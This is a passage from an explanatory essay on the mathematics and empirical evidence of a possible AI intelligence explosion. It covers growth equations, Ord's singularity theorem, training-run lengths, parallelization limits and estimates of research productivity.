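We can test I = T log T as an approximate solution. Its rate of growth is log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T + log log T. When T is large, log T is much larger than the other terms, so the two sides of the equation are nearly equal. Intelligence therefore grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. When T doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, intelligence grows by a factor of about 2.2.

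The derivation is sound, so the argument depends on its premise, which is severe. It implies that a designer with an intelligence of 10 million would make progress only seven times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10.

Chess is weak evidence for this. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord explains in the Forethought paper, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. Chess programs also don't design their successors, so their ratings can't show how much a better designer speeds up design.

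Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess, so the argument gives little reason to expect growth as slow as T log T.

### Can a program make a better program?

Yampolskiy collects many other possible obstacles and offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. The proof starts with a program that can't solve some problem. If the program could rewrite itself into a version that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of its own method. The original program could then solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction.

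This proof ignores time. A program might need a million years to solve a problem directly, but only a year to write a successor that solves it in a day. In Yampolskiy's sense, the original program could already solve the problem, but in practice the successor would be a great improvement.

Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information. If each version produces the next without outside input, the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add at most about 20 bits.

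The proof is valid for a closed system, but information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine perfect play. A program that has worked out good moves from the rules may contain almost no new information, but it plays far better than one that has only the rules. AI research also isn't a closed system, because it takes in new data and experimental results.

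Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of mathematical logic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that demanded such a proof before accepting a successor with the same logic might never accept one. AI companies instead test each new model, which provides weaker evidence than a proof but lets the work continue.

Testing has weaknesses that make some of Yampolskiy's less mathematical objections more convincing. A new version may be better at chess but worse at poker, and nobody has a settled way to test intelligence far above the tester's own. Small errors could also build up over many generations until a system misjudges its successors. Careful testing can reduce these risks, but it takes time, so the risks could slow improvement even if they don't limit its final level.

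Yampolskiy also suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. That would rule out self-improvement only if it required full understanding, and engineers regularly improve neural networks they don't fully understand.

### Where improvement might stop

In the Forethought paper, Ord lists six levels at which a self-improving system might stall:

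- **Intelligence itself:** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything.
- **Resources:** The best possible hardware and algorithms would still have limited matter and energy. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware:** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
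- **The type of algorithm:** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computer.
- **Training data:** Some skills depend on knowledge that people rarely write down, so a very intelligent system might still lack them.
- **The starting system:** Shortcomings in the first AI could end the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

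More computing power directly raises only the resource limit. It may also help a system find a better type of chip or algorithm, but that would take a discovery as well as more operations.

An AI system that stopped improving below the limits of intelligence could be far more capable than any person and still make serious mistakes. Ord points out that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to those limits, and so describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

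The stopping point also affects whether different projects would end up with similar systems. Yampolskiy predicts that self-improving systems would converge on the same design if intelligence has an upper limit and there is only one smallest program that reaches it. If systems stop improving before that limit, two projects could end at very different levels of intelligence because one had better data or a better starting system. The weaker system might start improving again after its developers collected the missing data or switched to another type of algorithm.

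## What kind of growth would the feedback loop produce?

Before self-improving AI reaches any limit, its progress could speed up, slow down or continue at a steady percentage rate. The outcome depends on how the extra research labour from better AI compares with the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

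If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the same growing workforce finishes them in 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and at that rate infinitely many would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but progress speeds up in this one because the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two while the workforce doubles.

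### The standard equation

The usual model of this process comes from the economist Charles Jones, who developed it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast A is increasing, and E is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. That makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

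The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve halves each time the software doubles in quality.

To keep the growth rate constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of A requires 2^(β/λ) times as much labour. The ratio r = λ/β is known as the returns to research effort. For each doubling of A, labour has to quadruple if r is 0.5, double if r is 1, and grow by 41 per cent if r is 2. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the human population, and with it the supply of researchers, was growing too.

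### What full automation changes

After full automation, the supply of research labour depends on the software itself. If a better program needs half as much computing to do the same work, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = c · A^(1+λ−β)

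where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing by A again gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c · A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, which makes growth exponential, and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of the software doubles the labour, which is just enough for the next doubling to take the same time if r is 1, and more than enough if r is higher.

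The letter r means different things in different papers. In the Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Toby Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues also use the exponent, which they call the total elasticity. It is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1 per cent.

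### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI research. The ratio r is then about 1.39, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
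3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace of software progress. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The table shows the same calculation for two lower values of r. For r = 0.7, with λ = 1 and β = 1.43, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last.

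| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 176 |

Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold in every column, but take less than a year and a half in one column and more than 14 years in another.

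If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last, but growth never stops. With r = 0.7 and these values of λ and β, A eventually grows roughly as time to the power of 2.3, and the equation sets no upper limit on it. Progress can still be fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 but full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

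The 17-month figure depends heavily on its starting point. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although they estimate that full automation could give one company the equivalent of millions of researchers. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 1 and β were lower in proportion, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

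With the original values, all the later doublings together take less than two more months, so the equation reaches infinity about 19 months after the start, soon after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down before then, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The model is also mostly untested at such speeds, since economists have checked it against growth of a few per cent a year.

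### Why an acceleration might not last

The calculation also assumes that λ and β stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" instead, because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total compute needed would fall by only about half. Progress could accelerate at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

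Some of the software may also be near its limit. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a fixed power of A. Other equations allow growth that keeps accelerating forever without reaching infinity. The table gives examples from the appendix to the Forethought paper, leaving out constant factors.

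| Speed of progress, dA/dt | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | No |
| √A | In proportion to t² | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Doubly exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Singular | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Singular | Yes |
| A² | Singular | Yes |

Singular growth is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The kind that the standard equation produces is called hyperbolic.

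The difference comes from how the doubling times add up. Suppose dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1. The first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. The total never exceeds one year, however many doublings there are, so A passes every finite level before the year ends.

If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A (using natural logarithms). This rate eventually exceeds any fixed percentage, so A overtakes every exponential. Starting from A = 2, the first four doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8.

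The same result follows from log A, which increases at A's percentage growth rate. That rate is itself log A, so log A grows exponentially. This means that log A, and therefore A, is finite at every date. Felten's equation, dI/dT = log I, gives much slower growth because it does not multiply log I by I.

AI progress could follow A log A if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log A, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers this plausible but unlikely in the continuous model, because growth could take a slower form if ideas became even slightly harder to find. Growth of this general kind becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each turn of the loop takes.

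Human population growth looked singular for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which gives dA/dt = cA², where A is the population. Under that equation the population reaches infinity at a finite date, but the actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. *From AGI to ASI* expects finite systems in general to behave similarly, with frictions slowing growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite.

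### Better researchers or more of them?

In the derivation, A stands for "software quality", which is easy to define only if improvement means that the software needs less computing to run. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing, a company can run twice as many, so A has a natural unit. Ord points out that a model based on this definition describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

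Capability gains are harder to fit into the model. If a better training method produces a more intelligent system, the modeler has to decide how many old systems the new one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this potentially questionable. The assumption also affects their estimate of r. They base that estimate on training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers depends more directly on the cost of running them.

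The standard model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own version of r:

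r_E = λη / β (efficiency)

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) (capability)

When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one research task can replace another. If η is 1, r_E equals the standard r.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI researchers become abundant, but the tasks that still need humans hold up progress. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the fixed stock of chips has to be split among them, so fewer AI workers are available for each one. Unlike the standard calculation, this model allows an explosion without full automation, provided the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough.

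Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold of 1 that a small error could reverse the answer. When the inputs vary across plausible ranges, both estimates exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

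The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing the quality of researchers with their number, because in the model, better work within a single task is still equivalent to more work.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

People who agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent might still disagree on how much more intelligent it is. Suppose a chess program's Elo rating rises by 50 points a year, from 2,000 to 2,500 over ten years. Its rating grows linearly, by 25 per cent in total. Over the same period, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 33 per cent a year, and end up 18 times as high.

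Both scales are valid, so a claim that AI progress is exponential, or that research has diminishing returns, means little without a stated scale. The same is true of claims that growth is faster than exponential. If A grows doubly exponentially, log A grows only exponentially, so two researchers could measure the same systems accurately, one using A and the other log A, and disagree about whether the growth rate was rising.

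Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale. If A passes every finite level before a certain date, log A does too, because log A grows without limit whenever A does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can go to infinity without the other. Researchers looking for singular growth can use either one.

### When a measure reaches infinity

Other pairs of measures are not similar. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one of every hundred hours of work, so its average time between mistakes is 100 hours. If the rate falls to one hour in a thousand, the average rises to 1,000 hours. If the system stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite. Meanwhile, the share of hours without a mistake rises only from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then 100.

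Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. The best-known case is at the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations gave an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in different coordinates.

A popular measure of AI ability could have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would take. This is called the AI's time horizon, and Ord compares it to the average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's tests, however long they were. But it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do the same work with far less compute or solve much harder problems.

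Even unlimited computing power might not produce every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Progress could level off in work that no program can reliably judge.

Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capabilities separately, and the two could also diverge. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last, but adds only half as much to AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy. Efficiency would then improve faster and faster, while the gain in usefulness per month would fall by about a third with each doubling. Broad abilities would accelerate too only if the benefit they get from each improvement in efficiency did not shrink too quickly.

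### What measurements can establish

AI capability can grow at a rising rate without reaching infinity in a finite time, although the standard equation would imply otherwise. Suppose that capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would be over 1,000 times its starting level after a year, and still finite at every later date.

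More precise measurements might not settle whether growth would be singular, with A reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose researchers find that a 1 per cent rise in A makes progress 1.1 per cent faster. If the true equation is dA/dt = A^1.1, growth is singular. But dA/dt = A log A gives the same measurement when A is about 22,000, and under that equation A never reaches infinity. After another doubling of A, the figure would still be 1.1 per cent under the first equation and about 1.094 per cent under the second. No current measure of AI ability is precise enough to detect that difference.

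A ceiling could be equally hard to see. The simplest equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the highest level that A can reach. When A is at 1 per cent of K, the term with K in it slows growth by only 1 per cent, so the curve looks almost exactly exponential. Slow growth today doesn't rule out singular growth either, because a later change, such as AI learning a skill it had lacked, could make up for it.

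Ord concludes in the Forethought paper that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how the exponent changes and how short each turn of the feedback loop can become.

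Ord adds that AI progress could become dangerously fast even without these exotic kinds of growth, if automation made everything happen ten times as fast but left the shape of the growth curve unchanged.

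## How short can one turn of the loop become?

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The computers would go through infinitely many doublings within four years. The example goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and Toby Ord discusses it in the Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions. Ord points out that it leaves a lot out. Each doubling of chip speed has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and physics limits how fast chips can get. Every new generation of chips also takes time to manufacture, and doubling how fast designers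 think wouldn't double how fast a factory is built.

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the same idea into equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), computer speed V grows exponentially with the world's knowledge W, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, computers improve exponentially. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, or dW/dt = V, and the solution is

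V = 1 / (1 − t)

which is infinite at t = 1. With Solomonoff's two-year first doubling, that is about 2.9 years from the start. Solomonoff's sum gives four years because his researchers have to wait for each doubling to finish before they speed up, while Moravec's get faster all the time.

Moravec also found that the machines don't have to improve exponentially for the total time to be finite. If the first turn takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, all the turns together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total has no upper limit, though a million turns take 29 years.

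### Improvement in steps

The generation time is the time between one improvement and the next one it makes possible. A new training method, for example, helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model. The continuous equations leave out this delay. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short don't need to be modelled, but a turn of the AI loop can take months or years.

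The delay can determine whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If A instead increases by A² once a year, it rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four years. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought growth of this kind was already visible in long-run data, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

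Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact condition for growth in steps to be singular. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

In words, infinitely many turns must fit into a finite time, and capability must still grow without bound.

If the turns fit into a finite time and their gains have no finite total, the loop completes infinitely many turns by a certain date and passes every finite level of capability before then. Both conditions are necessary. If the turns don't fit into a finite time, only finitely many are complete by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never pass that total, however many turns there are.

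Ord illustrates the theorem with two loops:

- In one, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. Growth is never singular, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total.
- In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Growth is singular, because the turns add up to about 100.6 years and the gains have no finite total.

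The second loop takes about 64 years to raise A by 100. The first would be far more dangerous to live through, even though only the second counts as singular. The theorem shows that singular growth depends on how quickly the turns get shorter, but it can't be used to judge which loop is more dangerous.

A falling doubling time is therefore weak evidence of singular growth. Suppose each turn takes 30 days, and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 30 days to 15, 7.5 and 3.75, and if the pattern continues it approaches zero. But the generation time is still 30 days, so growth can't be singular.

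### What a minimum generation time would do

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows how much faster Solomonoff's computers would become if each turn had a minimum length.

| Shortest possible turn | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 times | Infinite | – |
| One month | 4 times | 64 times | 262,144 times |
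| Six months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

The minimum length of a turn makes no difference for the first three years. Once turns reach that minimum, growth becomes exponential, with speed doubling twelve times a year if the minimum is one month and twice a year if it is six months. If each turn added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would become linear.

Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

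1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its present rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the turns get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The turns reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches its upper limit and levels off.

The order assumes that each turn multiplies capability by the same factor and that progress reaches the rate limit before the level limit. If it reached the level limit first, there might be no third phase.

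### How long real loops take

AI companies improve their systems in several ways that take very different amounts of time. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns most of its abilities from a huge amount of data. Post-training comes afterwards and improves particular skills or changes how the model behaves.

| Improvement | Typical time for one turn |
|---|---|
| New instructions or tools for an AI agent | Seconds to hours |
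| Post-training an existing model | Days to weeks |
| Pretraining a new model | Up to three months or more |
| A new way of making chips | Years to decades |

Ord thinks the fastest loops can't drive an explosion by themselves, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may improve for a while, but the underlying model stays the same, so the gains soon run out.

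A full generation takes longer than a training run because researchers also need time to find improvements worth training into the next model. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Record-breaking releases come more often. In Epoch AI's index of overall AI capability, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, o1 broke it 96 days later, a Google model then took the lead, and OpenAI's o3 set a new record 120 days after o1.

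Release dates are an imperfect measure of generation time because a new release may be an old model with more post-training, and companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Why training runs may stop getting longer

The training runs of the largest language models have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which studied 38 models. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Algorithms and chips keep improving during a long run, so a company that starts later can finish on the same date with a better model.

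A simple version of the calculation gives almost exactly this figure. Suppose a company has to finish by a fixed date and trains for T years. A longer run does more computing, in proportion to T, but it has to start earlier with worse technology. If technology improves continuously at a rate g, each year of earlier starting divides the value of the computing by e^g. The company therefore wants to maximise

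T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and T is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the trend since 2020, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although the interval for that date extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

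If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best run length of about 32 days. The three-month run is therefore partly a choice that suits today's pace, and companies would have good reason to shorten it if progress sped up.

It is less clear how well the formula describes companies' decisions. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared an earlier version of Epoch AI's model with past training runs. The runs' lengths were consistent with all but the tightest of the model's upper limits, but the data did not support the model's explanation of how developers choose a length.

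### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Davidson's note gives two very different estimates of the delay from having to train each new model from scratch. The simpler one starts from the guess that, after full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company also has to halve its training time. It can do that by doubling training efficiency once more, so that an equally capable model takes half the compute to train. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

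The delay is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate faster. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Adding one more doubling makes the acceleration take nearly 40 per cent longer.

Davidson's other estimate comes from a simulation in which full automation arrives while training runs are still long. Software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

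| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but doesn't prevent it. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first, or companies find large gains that need no retraining.

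The two estimates differ because the simpler one assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over the research. Automation has so far been gradual, which favours the smaller delay. But Epoch AI found that runs were getting longer, so a company's runs might well still take three months or more when its research becomes fully automated.

Even if each turn always took three months, progress could be very fast if each turn brought a large enough gain. For AI to make a year of progress every month, each new model would have to contain three years of progress at today's rate. If the training compute needed halves every 4.5 months, that is a 256-fold gain in efficiency per model. Researchers can look for such gains while the previous model is still training, but only with the AI they already have.

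### Work that has to be done in sequence

Full automation could give a company millions of AI researchers, but some research has to wait for earlier results. If ten week-long experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks however many researchers the company has.

Extra researchers can sometimes finish such a chain sooner by preparing for every outcome. If each experiment has two possible results, a team could run at once all 1,023 experiments that might be needed, and finish in a week. With a hundred possible results per experiment, the team would need about 10¹⁸ experiments, far too many to run.

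Sequential steps can limit the speed of a project even when they take up little of its time. If a tenth of the time goes on steps that nobody can shorten, unlimited help with everything else makes the project at most ten times as fast. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build human-level AI, argues that funding has a similar limit. Funding can pay for several approaches to a problem at once, but it helps much less when problems have to be solved in order or tests are slow.

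The standard growth equation has no such limit, because doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. A large enough team could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast with today's tools. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

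Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is smaller:

useful effort = min(E, P)

E is the effort available, and P is the most effort researchers can use at once with current methods of dividing, coordinating and combining work. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example.

The outcome of full automation then depends on how quickly P grows. If P keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If P grows only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not indefinitely.

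AI researchers have some advantages over human researchers here. New copies start with the same knowledge, don't need years of education, and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time jump in P. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so they may all try the same ideas. Trammell suggests Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

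*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes another way the benefit of extra researchers could shrink. A growing AI workforce would probably first divide up the tasks that are easiest to share, leaving later researchers with work that is harder to split. In the standard equation, λ would then fall as the workforce grew, so estimates of λ from teams of human researchers would be too high for millions of AIs.

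There is very little data on this. *Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post, estimates that in March 2026 AI agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week, but that running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth of improvement. This suggests duplicated effort, which better coordination might reduce. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that nobody can forecast its timing well without knowing how fast P can grow.

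### Ways around the slow steps

Developers can avoid waiting for a new pretraining run by improving the same model through post-training and better tools. Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research cites an analysis in which single improvements of this kind were often equivalent to increasing training compute fivefold, and occasionally a hundredfold. At the recent pace of software progress, a fivefold gain takes about ten months. However, these improvements helped only with particular kinds of task, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much repeated post-training can improve a model.

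More efficient training would let a company shorten the pretraining run. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Cutting a three-month run to a single day would use up a 90-fold gain that could otherwise have gone into capability.

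Forethought suggests that training runs could eventually approach zero length in this way. Ord's view that they would reach a minimum seems more plausible, because training adjusts a model's numbers in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It then stayed near 3 minutes until July and reached 2 minutes 20 seconds about three months later. Progress was much slower after the first year, though the contest fixes both the hardware and the target, and a company training a large model has more freedom.

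Better extrapolation from small experiments would also save time. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. On the same chips, an experiment of that size would take about two hours instead of three months. Researchers could then test many rounds of ideas between large runs, but the company would still have to train the large model before using it for research.

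## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers?

Once AI research is fully automated, software progress speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. No company has fully automated its research, so economists estimate r from past periods, when the added researchers were people.

### How to estimate r

The simplest method needs only two growth rates. In the standard equation, the percentage growth rate of a technology A is E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort. If A has improved at a steady percentage rate while effort grew, the top and bottom of that fraction must have grown equally fast. This means that λ × g_E = β × g_A, where g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and of the technology. Rearranging gives

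r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

For example, if software efficiency doubles six times while research effort doubles four times, r is 1.5.

When growth is steady, economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which is r. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits the same history as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. To separate the two, economists need to see how progress responded in periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly. Estimates of λ and β are therefore less certain than estimates of r. This uncertainty affects the calculation of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, which uses both λ and β.

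### Chips, crops and drugs

The best-known evidence on research productivity comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They measured effort as an "effective" number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. For computer chips, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*, this number has grown nearly 20-fold since 1971, while the pace of progress stayed at about 35 per cent a year. For corn and soybeans, research grew sixfold on a broad definition and more than 20-fold on a narrow one, but yields did not rise any faster. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, because for long periods a constant amount of research kept their yields growing at a constant rate.

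Chan and colleagues list drug development among the fields where Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern. Thorstad cites a separate study, which found that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

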